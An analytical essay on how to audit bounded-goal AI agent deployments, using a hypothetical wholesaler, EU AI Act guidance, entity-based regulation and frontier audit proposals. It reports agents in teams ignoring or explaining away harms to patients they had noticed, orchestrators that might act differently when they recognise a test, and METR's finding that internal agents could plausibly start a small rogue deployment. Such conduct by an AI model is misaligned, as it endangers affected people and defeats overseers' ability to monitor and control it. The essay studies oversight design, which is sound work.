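If the wholesaler became the only supplier in its region, cafés would face the same prices whether a person or an AI had chosen the tasks. The difference therefore doesn't matter for a rule meant to prevent such concentrations of power. Obedient AI can make the problem worse. Ngo remarked that if a group of very capable AI systems all served the same person's intentions, that person would in effect be a dictator. The systems in his example have no ambitions of their own, so they would comply with a rule about AI incentives while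 still producing the concentration of power that the other rule is meant to prevent.

An auditor would have to look at what the controller gains across all deployments, so the firm is the smallest sensible unit to audit. It is less clear what a bounded aim could mean for a firm.

There is a good case that people with open-ended aims do nothing wrong when they use bounded tools. Firms rarely name a size at which they will stop growing, and states keep seeking more security. Both have used ships, clerks and computers for these aims, and nobody asked whether each had a bounded goal. Societies mostly use competition law, taxes, courts and elections to restrict what the powerful do, rather than what they aim for. A ban on open-ended human aims would cover even a bakery chain that hopes to keep opening shops. It would also remove much of the appeal of bounded AI, which is that people still choose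 the ends and machines only supply the means.

This argument is persuasive if the rule is only about the incentives of AI systems. It is weaker if the rule is about power, because ambitious people used to be limited partly by their need for other people's help. The wholesaler's 450 hours of agent time a day would once have required about 56 employees on eight-hour shifts. Employees can refuse an order, resign or tell a journalist what the firm is doing. Subagents that each see one small task are less likely to notice a pattern worth refusing. The argument also assumes that a person is really choosing the ends, which is doubtful when that person approves 150 proposals at a time.

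### When approval is only nominal

An owner who spends an hour a day on the list has 24 seconds for each task. Evidence from programming suggests that attention fades under this kind of load. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone is weak evidence that attention fades. But Anthropic also replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

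Anthropic was promoting an automatic replacement for these requests, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about how agents handled files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both describe approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

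Overseers may not improve with practice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of automation weakens the skills that overseers need. They draw on Bainbridge's 1983 paradox that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in. The wholesaler's owner might know every café in town at first but, after a year of approving lists, no longer know enough to spot a bad proposal.

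Still, someone who approves individual tasks carelessly may still control the work as a whole. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but approve nearly all of its individual requests. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them only when necessary, but reviews each one when the work affects other teams. An owner could likewise ignore most of the 150 tasks and keep control by deciding once a month which towns to enter.

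Automatic checks don't establish who is in control either. Anthropic's replacement blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, but it looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and for departures from what the user wants. A long series of harmless steps towards an aim that the user shares meets none of these criteria.

An auditor could check whether the approving owner is really the controller by looking for proposals that the owner rejected or changed, and seeing whether the orchestrator's later proposals reflected those decisions. A stronger test would borrow from Anthropic's experiment. With the firm's agreement, the auditor could add a proposal that clearly breaks the owner's stated policy, such as entering a town the owner has ruled out, and block it from running if the owner approves it. One such approval could be an oversight,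 but if the owner approves these proposals month after month, the orchestrator is choosing the tasks in practice, and the auditor should examine its aim as if the owner were absent.

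## When should several agents be audited as one deployment?

Auditing agents one at a time is enough only if they behave in a group much as they would alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the same jobs to a single agent and to a team, all running on the same model. The teams usually did worse on safety, sometimes by a wide margin.

### What changes when agents work in a team

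One job was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 synthetic patient records to learn from. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case of sepsis was fatal. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both was impossible in the test, where 28 of the 100 patients had sepsis. The safety goal required treating at least 27 people, which alone would cost $108,000, and the budget for all 100 patients was $100,000.

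The single agent wrote the whole program. In the team, a project manager split the program into eight modules and gave each to a different coding agent. The agents could not message each other, but they shared a folder, and any of them could have run the finished program. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the sepsis detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. In an average run, the team's software missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

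More capable models did not always have larger gaps. On another job, building a program to recommend 50 news articles, the teams' programs let through more misinformation than the single agents' did. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. When the agents wrote consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 had a clear gap on a score for ethical conduct, and most other models had smaller ones. An auditor therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different job.

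Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the complete program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Averaged across the five models, at least one agent in the basic team noticed the harm in 27% of sepsis runs. Agents in teams were also more likely than single agents to ignore a problem they had noticed, explain it away or leave it to someone else.

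These behaviours account for most of the gap on the sepsis task. Averaged over the five models, the gap shrank from 24 points to 4 after adjusting for whether any agent had tested, noticed and tried to fix. Srinivasan and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove causation, because they observed the behaviours and did not assign them. On the news task, the same adjustment explained only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant.

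The sepsis result suggests a problem with requiring bounded tasks. Agents in teams tended to stay within their own module even when they saw a harm they would have fixed if working alone. This is reasonable for each agent, since developers train models to follow instructions closely and an agent that strays from its task can also do damage. But a tightly bounded task may also give an agent a reason to leave responsibility for the overall result to others. The experiment did not compare tight bounds with loose ones, so we don't know how much of the gap between teams and agents working alone comes from the bounds.

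Having agents review each other's modules did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole program. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close it either. A group chat helped two of the more capable models close part of the gap.

In the most reliable remedy, the project manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work and put one coder in charge of the finished program's safety, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, teams with this arrangement caught a share of cases 32 points higher than the basic teams did, which put them slightly ahead of the single agents. On the news task, these teams came within a few points of the single agent for four of the five models, but stayed 8 points behind for Opus 4.6.

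A component audit could easily miss this remedy. An auditor who inspected only the agent that reads patient files would see much the same agent and task whether or not the team had a safety lead. The safety lead also needs wider access than the other coders, so an auditor whose checklist favors narrow permissions might mark the team down for having one.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, on goals chosen to conflict, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to other deployments. They also cite Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025), who found that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe by itself. Both results support auditing agents together, but they concern unsafe conduct, not whether a group's aim is open-ended. Every team in the sepsis experiment had a bounded aim: to build one program and stop. The wholesaler's agents could pass every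 test of this kind and still serve their owner's open-ended aim.

### Testing the assembled deployment

An auditor can test a group of agents as a whole if the group can behave differently from its members. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), a report from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, argues that analysing agents one at a time cannot establish that the group is safe, because some failures arise only when agents interact. For instance, errors can spread from one agent to the next, and agents may confirm each other's mistakes instead of checking for them.

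One of their examples is a company where one agent processes new employees, another gives them computer access and a third sets up their pay. Suppose the first agent records someone's starting date a month early. The other two work correctly with the date they receive, so the company gives that person access and pay for a month before they start work. Separate tests of the access and pay agents would find nothing wrong.

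Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, starting with simulation and gradually exposing the real world to the agents' mistakes. The early stages need a sandbox, a copy of the working environment where the agents' actions have no outside effects. Running the sandbox for many rounds makes sense because an error may need several exchanges to spread, and a single pass could end before that happens.

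A sandbox could also show whether the work ever stops, which Reid and colleagues were not asking. For the version of the wholesaler in which the owner is absent and an orchestrator issues the tasks, the auditor could connect the orchestrator and its subagents to simulated cafés, let forty of them sign up, and see whether the orchestrator still issues tasks to find more the next day. The rival wholesaler, which wants only forty new customers, should stop at that point. This test would distinguish the two firms even though they use identical subagents.

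No test of finite length can show that the work would go on forever. An orchestrator that plans to stop at 10,000 customers behaves the same at forty customers as one that will never stop. The auditor can partly avoid this problem by starting the simulation with the wholesaler already supplying every café in the region. If the orchestrator then starts planning for the next region, that is strong evidence of an open-ended aim after a single round. This also requires much less simulation than years of growth at 150 tasks a day.

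Other limits are harder to avoid. Simulated cafés will not respond quite as real ones do. Reid and colleagues acknowledge fundamental limits to what any assessment before deployment can establish, so they want evidence from several methods, including records of real operation and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. They focus on failures caused by unreliable models and say less about deception, so their methods may work less well on an orchestrator that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

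Their report also focuses more on how agents interact than on the people who supervise them. At the wholesaler with a hands-on owner, the auditor most needs to test the owner, who chooses the tasks. The auditor could ask the owner to play through the simulation, but an owner who knows why the auditor is asking can stop at forty customers.

Before a sandbox test, someone must also decide which agents to include. Reid and colleagues consider only a single organisation that controls all its agents, not deployments that span several organisations. Even within one organisation, the auditor needs a reason to include one agent and leave out another.

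### The European Commission's test

Regulators have had to draw similar lines, the European Commission probably in the most detail. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places special requirements on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. It can class a system as high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and border control. The requirements for these listed uses begin to apply on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

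The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the general rules for AI systems cover agents too, and describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary. How the Act applies to several agents therefore depends largely on where one AI system ends and the next begins.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) treat several AI systems as one if their "combined intended purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision". If the combination's intended use is on the list of high-risk uses, the whole combination is high-risk. The Commission applies the same principle to agents that coordinate through linked actions, provided the actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

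One way to apply the test is to start from a decision about somebody, such as whether to invite an applicant to an interview, and work backwards to every AI system that influences it. A system's influence is material if it affects the substance of the decision and so its outcome, whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

The Commission says the test is meant to stop firms from avoiding the rules by splitting up a system. Without it, a firm could divide a hiring tool into one program that sorts applications, another that scores them and a third that summarises the scores, then argue that each does too little to be high-risk.

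That argument would otherwise have some force, because the Act exempts certain systems with a listed use. The provider, the party that develops or markets a system, may exempt one that performs only a narrow procedural task, prepares the ground for someone else's assessment, improves work a person has already finished, or spots departures from past patterns of decisions. A system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate them, cannot be exempted.

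The exemption for preparatory tasks is narrow. A system that gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions could qualify, because that information is general, but one that recommends what to do about a particular claim could not. The provider decides whether an exemption applies, and must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can check the decision, order corrections and fine a provider who misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

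A procedural or preparatory part of a larger system can keep its exemption only if it is "genuinely separable" and its output does not feed into the examination of an individual case. The Commission also leaves out separable components that were put into service independently and contribute nothing to the high-risk purpose.

Another paragraph of the European Commission's draft denies the exemption to any system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without requiring any influence on a decision. Read literally, this would make a harmless file sorter high-risk if it has a listed use and works alongside agents. The paragraph cites an earlier one on a different subject, so the breadth may be a drafting error. If the Commission keeps the wording, the boundary will be considerably wider for agents than for other software.

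Under the draft, a provider also can't make a high-risk system low-risk simply by requiring a person to approve its output, because human involvement cannot change what the system is for. Auditors of bounded goals could reasonably adopt the same principle, since people readily approve what agents propose.

The guidelines were apparently still a draft in late November 2026. The Commission closed its consultation on 23 July, and the developments section of *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, mentions no final version. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the Commission plans to adopt one by the end of the year. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

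### A recruitment platform in four parts

The appliedAI Institute's *The hidden first step of AI Act compliance* describes a large employer that uses a recruitment platform made up of four AI tools from different suppliers. It gives a risk class for each tool and notes that the platform as a whole serves a single purpose, recruitment, which is likely to be high-risk. The paper seems to predate the draft guidelines, so the last column below applies the Commission's test to its example.

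| Tool | Supplier | Class by itself | Probable result under the draft test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé screening | Platform vendor | High-risk | High-risk |
| Video-interview analysis | Outside company, through the vendor's platform | High-risk | High-risk |
| Assistant that drafts interview notes | The employer | Transparency duties | Part of the high-risk whole |
| Dashboard on candidates' experience | Another vendor | Low risk | Outside, if it plays no part in choosing candidates |

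The résumé and video tools are high-risk however the employer draws the boundary. The assistant's note-drafting looks like clerical help when considered alone, but it uses data from both tools, and its notes can affect hiring if recruiters read them before choosing a candidate. If the assistant describes a candidate as hesitant, it has evaluated that candidate, so the employer would find it hard to claim the exemption for preparatory tasks.

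The dashboard summarises feedback on the process that candidates gave after their interviews. If the employer uses it only to improve future interviews, it doesn't affect decisions about applicants. But if candidates give feedback before the employer has made a decision, and a recruiter can see that one of them complained about the interview, the dashboard could influence who gets the job. Whether it belongs to the same deployment depends on who sees the results and when, which an auditor could not learn by inspecting the dashboard alone.

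The draft is also somewhat unclear about how a component can be excluded. The law firm Freshfields reads it as excluding only separable parts that do procedural or preparatory work. The dashboard does neither, so on this reading it might fall inside the high-risk system. The Commission's text seems to allow more exclusions, because a separate sentence covers independent components that do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. Even then, the employer would have to argue that a dashboard built into the platform was put into service independently of it.

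Drawing the boundary doesn't settle who is responsible for what lies inside it. The platform vendor supplied the core, two other companies supplied parts, and the employer built and connected the assistant. The appliedAI Institute advises firms to document why they drew the boundary where they did and to assign duties in their contracts. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how to divide responsibilities among suppliers and users.

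### The wholesaler under the draft test

The Commission's test works for recruitment because there is a decision to start from and recruitment is on the list. The wholesaler has no such decision, and its agents look for cheaper cups, buy advertising and write to cafés, none of which is a listed use. If EU law applies to the firm, the agents probably meet the part of the test about linked actions, since each day's agents use what earlier ones found. But those actions don't serve a high-risk purpose, so linking them doesn't make the combination high-risk.

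This makes sense for the guidelines, because the Commission wrote them for a law that protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and a firm's wish to grow doesn't by itself threaten any of these. But it means a regulator enforcing bounded goals could not rely on the AI Act to define a deployment.

The test could still cover part of the wholesaler's work for unrelated reasons. If the firm started offering credit, three agents might gather information about a café's owner, score it and set a credit limit. Assessing the creditworthiness of individuals is a listed use, so the three agents together would be high-risk if the owner ran the café as a sole trader and they evaluated the owner's personal finances. If they used only business data, the Commission's examples suggest that they would not be high-risk. In either case, an authority would be examining the credit agents, not the firm's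 expansion.

Classification is also difficult because it depends on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider has in mind. Documents such as instructions, sales materials and technical documentation provide the evidence of that purpose, and the provider has to assess it before the system goes on the market or into service. The wholesaler's owner rents general-purpose agents and combines them differently every morning. The company that sells the agents doesn't know the wholesaler's plans, and nobody at the wholesaler has any reason to write down the purpose of each day's combination in advance.

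The AI Act does cover high-risk uses of general-purpose tools. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that a user who uses such a tool for a high-risk purpose may take on the provider's obligations. The European Commission's draft also covers sellers. If the seller presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk, especially where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise.

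This means that each of the wholesaler's agents could count as high-risk because somebody else might use it to screen job applicants. The seller would then have to meet the Act's requirements for the product, but even if the Act covered every agent in this way, nobody would have examined the aim the wholesaler uses them for.

An auditor could still use the Commission's method but start from a different decision. For a rule about bounded goals, that decision is which task to issue next. Agents would belong to the same deployment if their results materially influence that decision, or influence how another agent carries out its task.

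At the wholesaler, this would include the agent that finds unhappy cafés, because its list determines who gets a letter, and the agent that looks for cheaper cups, because the price it finds affects what the firm can offer. An agent that only calculates the staff's wages would probably stay outside. The links would count even when they pass through a person, as when the owner reads the sales figures and types out the day's tasks. The boundary would therefore contain much the same agents for the hands-on, approving and absent owners.

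The adapted test fails for the timer that issues the same 150 tasks every morning and ignores the results. None of its agents influences what comes next, so they would count as 150 separate agents under the test, even though their total spending has no limit. To catch that arrangement, an auditor would need to ask who controls the agents or pays for them.

### The costs of a wide or narrow boundary

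A boundary that is too wide wastes money. The appliedAI Institute warns that firms may apply high-risk requirements to components that don't need them, or take on a provider's duties for tools they merely use. Similarly, Borak (2026) reports in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups fear the Commission's draft would cover too many systems, including general-purpose AI.

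A wide boundary also gives an auditor of bounded goals more records to read and more changes to track. If the wholesaler's wages agent is part of the deployment, replacing it could reopen the audit, even though the change has nothing to do with the firm's expansion. A firm might respond by leaving useful tools unconnected, or by connecting them without telling the auditor.

An audit with too narrow a boundary can miss what it was meant to find. In the sepsis experiment, an auditor who tested Mythos Preview as a single agent would have had no warning of the 59-point drop when it worked in a team. A narrow boundary also rewards firms for splitting their work into smaller pieces, which takes little effort when an orchestrator does it.

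An audit boundary that is too narrow is harder to notice than one that is too wide. A firm that has to document an irrelevant agent knows about it and can object, as the business groups did before the guidelines were final. An overly narrow boundary produces a clean report, which the people who rely on it may have no reason to question. This is a good argument for starting with a wide boundary and making the firm justify each exclusion.

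The Commission similarly interprets exemptions narrowly and expects the provider to record why one applies. The wholesaler could likewise get its wages agent excluded by showing from the logs that neither the orchestrator nor the owner uses the agent's results to choose tasks. The exclusion would end if that changed, for example if the orchestrator began using wage costs to decide which town to enter next.

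## Should the firm be audited instead of its agents?

If a timer issues the same 150 tasks every morning, one firm pays for all of them, so an auditor who starts from the firm would find them in its accounts even though none of them influences another. The audit would also cover the owner, whether the owner types out tasks, approves a list or leaves an orchestrator to run. But most existing arguments for starting from the firm concern the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, and the wholesaler only rents agents.

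### Regulating developers as entities

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on advanced AI should apply to companies based on characteristics of the company itself, such as how much it spends on research. They contrast this with laws that apply when a company trains a certain kind of model or when someone uses AI for a certain purpose.

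Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of a model-based law is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and an amendment narrowed it to those whose training also used at least $100 million of computing. The training threshold was a rough stand-in for danger. They accept that laws often need stand-ins, but this one became outdated. OpenAI's o1 got better answers by working longer on each question, which a training threshold doesn't measure. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold.

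The operations are also hard to count. A legislature would have to decide whether to include the computing that produced artificial training data, the part of a failed run that engineers had to repeat, and all the computing a model does after release if it keeps learning. Each question has several defensible answers, and companies would have a reason to favour whichever keeps them under the threshold.

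One of the objections applies almost unchanged to the wholesaler. A developer can run dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel on parts of one problem, and each model may be under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume such a group is less dangerous than a single large model. A threshold for each model therefore has the same weakness as a spending cap for each task.

If a law were instead triggered by a dangerous property, such as a tendency to deceive, a developer could avoid it by never testing for deception. Similarly, the wholesaler's owner could stop writing business plans to avoid a rule triggered by open-ended aims.

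Laws that regulate how AI is used burden many more people. Texas legislators considered one, HB 1709, until March 2025. It would have required AI developers, distributors and business users other than small businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments for systems that could materially affect someone's access to jobs or services. The bill also counted minor choices leading to a final decision as decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan read the bill as meaning that a firm that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, since the algorithm affects who sees the advertisement. A deployment boundary that includes every agent with a material influence on the wholesaler's next task could expand similarly, because almost anything a firm learns may influence what it does next.

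Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for supervising the firm because they think AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers. American regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug that leaves the factory in good condition rarely becomes more dangerous through something the manufacturer does later. But they supervise much of finance through the institution, since a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. At an AI developer, a spy might steal a powerful algorithm or an employee might sabotage safety systems, and neither risk is a property of any model. A developer might also use a model internally to trade on financial markets, where the danger depends partly on the other software and people involved.

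The sample statute defines covered research as work to develop or train advanced models on large and varied data, with the express or foreseeable aim of matching or exceeding typical human thinking across many kinds of problem. It defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on such research in the last calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. This wording is only illustrative. A legislature could change the figure, count only spending on computing power, or cover only companies that meet two tests. It could also let a single large model bring the developer's other activities under the law.

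Once a company is covered, the law no longer needs to define where one of its models ends and another begins. A developer could report at regular intervals on dangerous behaviour in any of its systems, however it chooses to divide them, and report major decisions between those reports. This may be the most useful part of the proposal for an auditor of bounded tasks, because a firm that has to report on all its agents gains nothing by describing them as thirty deployments instead of one.

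Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what else the law should require, which could range from publishing some facts about risky work to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear plants. They also concede that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far below any spending threshold. They argue that the leading developers would still need special rules in that case, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else, which includes the wholesaler.

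### When a firm divides itself

A spending threshold gives a company a reason to split into several smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has long dealt with such splits. Courts can "pierce the veil" of a company and hold its owners liable, and in some bankruptcies they pool the assets and debts of related companies. Labour law can treat companies that are separate on paper as one employer, and banking regulators look for common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such methods to work even better for frontier AI, because there are so few developers that an artificial split would be obvious. This argument is weaker for wholesalers, since a regulator could hardly know them all.

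California has since written a rule of this kind into law with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heavier duties apply to large frontier developers. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. A rich company therefore can't escape the heavier duties by moving its training work into a subsidiary with no income, because the parent's revenue still counts.

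Counting affiliates together would also be useful in a rule about agents. Suppose a government required a firm to report only if it issued more than 50 agent tasks a day. The wholesaler's owner could register ten companies and give each 15 of the 150 tasks. None would have to report, even if together they grew to 500 tasks a day. If the rule counted affiliates together, the owner would be over the limit on the first day.

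The count depends on who controls whom. Accountants have their own tests for control, but counting gets harder when parts of the group are in other countries. The count would also leave out a haulage company that works for the wholesaler under an ordinary contract, because a customer doesn't normally control its supplier.

### Auditing the whole organisation

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) apply similar thinking to audits. They want outside experts with secure access to confidential information to check leading AI developers' claims about safety and security. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a company in isolation and treats the result as a verdict on the whole. Anyone who relied on the audit of the wholesaler's advertising subagent to say that the firm was bounded would be making this error.

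In their account, risk comes from how a company's digital systems, computing hardware and governance interact. A model can do harm even if the company never releases it, so they want auditors to examine the AI that staff use internally, the company's information security and how it makes safety decisions. The audits would look for deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. An agent that pursues the wrong goal would count as unintended behaviour, but the audits would probably not consider an owner who wants to expand forever and whose agents do exactly as they are told.

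Ball and Ramakrishnan are both among the paper's many authors, so its preference for the organisation as a unit isn't independent support for theirs.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, which was the best practice when they wrote, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors use more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and look more broadly at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues would start all frontier developers at AAL-1 and want the most advanced ones to reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-3, auditors assume still less, and at AAL-4 they can rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the result. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was technically or organisationally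 feasible in January 2026.

The levels are meant for AI developers, but they fit the wholesaler fairly well. At roughly AAL-1, an auditor might test one orchestrator and ask the owner what the firm is trying to do. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare the owner's answer with budget approvals, task logs and interviews with staff. The auditor would need something close to AAL-4 to rule out a second account with another set of agents.

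An audit of a firm's aim would also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when one of them no longer holds. The wholesaler's owner could sincerely decide on Tuesday to stop at forty new customers and drop the idea on Wednesday, without changing any software.

### How much access a company-wide review takes

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has tried reviewing whole companies. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also shared confidential information about how staff used and monitored AI and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what it could disclose, and then published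 a joint report that the companies had no right to veto.

METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not have made it very hard to remove. A reviewer looking for rogue agents more or less has to start from the company, since no inventory of approved deployments would list them. METR designed the exercise to assess companies rather than particular models, and to run periodically rather than with each release.

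The companies were well protected. Until they approved the use of their confidential information, any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. They could also redact what they had shared, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it seemed highly relevant to the conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that it wanted to preserve working relationships and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It wants future assessments to follow clearer standards on what companies must disclose, and has separately published a proposal for better informing the public about loss-of-control risks.

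Two reviews of Anthropic from the autumn of 2026 suggest that deeper access may reduce what can be published. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review and removed nothing. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive.

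The deeper review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed in November and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Even the people who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in more than one way. Readers have to take more on trust in this review than in the first, though access may not be the only reason, since the two reviews dealt with different subjects.

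OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Both companies took these steps under public pledges, and a little-known wholesaler would face much less pressure to give outside assessors access.

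Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature even for the leading developers. She argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. An audit of a firm's aim would face the same problems. Her objection applies much less to an audit of spending, because firms report spending in figures and the methods for checking them are centuries old.

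### Firms that only use agents

Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier of AI development. Millions of businesses could use agents, and many have no compliance staff. The wholesaler's agents can spend at most $10.95 million a year, about 1% of the billion-dollar trigger, and they spend it on paper cups and advertising, not on AI research.

The reasons for the proposal also fit such firms poorly. Ball and Ramakrishnan set the threshold high to spare small companies and save regulators' limited time and expertise. They also object to laws regulating how AI is used because paperwork discourages businesses from experimenting with it, and a duty to admit auditors would surely discourage them too. A fault in a model that hundreds of millions of people use could disrupt many industries at once, whereas a fault at one wholesaler mostly affects its own customers and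 suppliers.

Part of their argument still applies. Risk can come from how a firm combines its tools, and a firm-wide rule avoids disputes about where one deployment ends. A government could adopt the same structure with a different trigger, such as how much a firm and its affiliates spend through agents in a year. A trigger of five million dollars would cover the wholesaler at its present rate of spending, but not a café that uses an agent to order milk.

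Firms in Britain already answer for what their agents do, because an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it, as UK regulators said in a joint statement on 30 October 2026. If the absent owner's orchestrator sent cafés misleading letters, the owner could not avoid responsibility by saying that the software had decided to send them. This gives the owner a reason to watch the orchestrator, but it doesn't limit the firm's growth. Responsibility matters only once the firm has broken some other rule, and expanding does not break any.

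### What a bounded firm could be

Company law lets a business seek profit without an upper limit, so a ban on open-ended aims would make most ordinary firms unlawful. A rule for firms would have to limit something else, such as how much they spend through agents, how many tasks their agents start without a human decision, or the areas in which the agents work.

A cap on spending is the easiest limit to check, because payments leave records, but the right number is hard to choose. If the cap were 5% of sales, it would double whenever sales doubled, and the wholesaler could grow forever without exceeding it. A fixed sum avoids this, but a sum that is generous for a corner shop would be too small for a supermarket chain to operate. The rule would also need a separate limit for cheap work such as letters to cafés.

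A limit on autonomous task issuance caps how many tasks can start between one human decision and the next. With a limit of 450, the absent owner's orchestrator would stop after three days unless somebody renewed its instructions. The approving owner could no longer accept a month's 4,500 tasks at once, and the hands-on owner would hardly notice the rule. A business could still grow as large as its owner liked, as long as a person kept deciding to continue. The limit would therefore suit a government that mainly wants people to be able to stop the work, but it would do little to prevent monopolies.

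Such a limit would be fairly easy to get around. The orchestrator could pack a week's work into each task, so the rule would still need the old caps of 200 dollars and three hours. The owner could also click a button every third day without reading anything, so an auditor would still have to check that the owner had reviewed what they approved.

Company law has a long history of limiting companies' areas of activity, and the results are discouraging. In 1875 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a railway-carriage maker's contract to finance the building of a railway in Belgium was void because that business was not among the purposes stated in the company's founding documents. Lawyers responded by listing every business a new company might conceivably enter. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, a company's purposes are unrestricted unless its articles restrict them.

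A firm asked to declare what its agents may do would probably also write "commerce". A limit such as "café supplies in three named counties" could work if a regulator had to approve the wording and any later change. That is close to a licence, which is a lot to require of a firm that sells cups. It seems more reasonable for a firm that supplies most of a region, which competition authorities may already be watching.

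### What the auditor would have to see

How far an audit intrudes depends largely on which limit it has to check. To judge the owner's aim, an auditor would want interviews, business plans, private messages and meeting minutes, which is close to the access that Anthropic gave METR. At the wholesaler, this would expose supplier prices and customer lists that rivals would want, as well as staff messages unrelated to agents, and the search might still find nothing. The possible harm probably justifies the expense and loss of privacy at the few companies that develop the most capable AI, but they would be hard to justify at a typical wholesaler.

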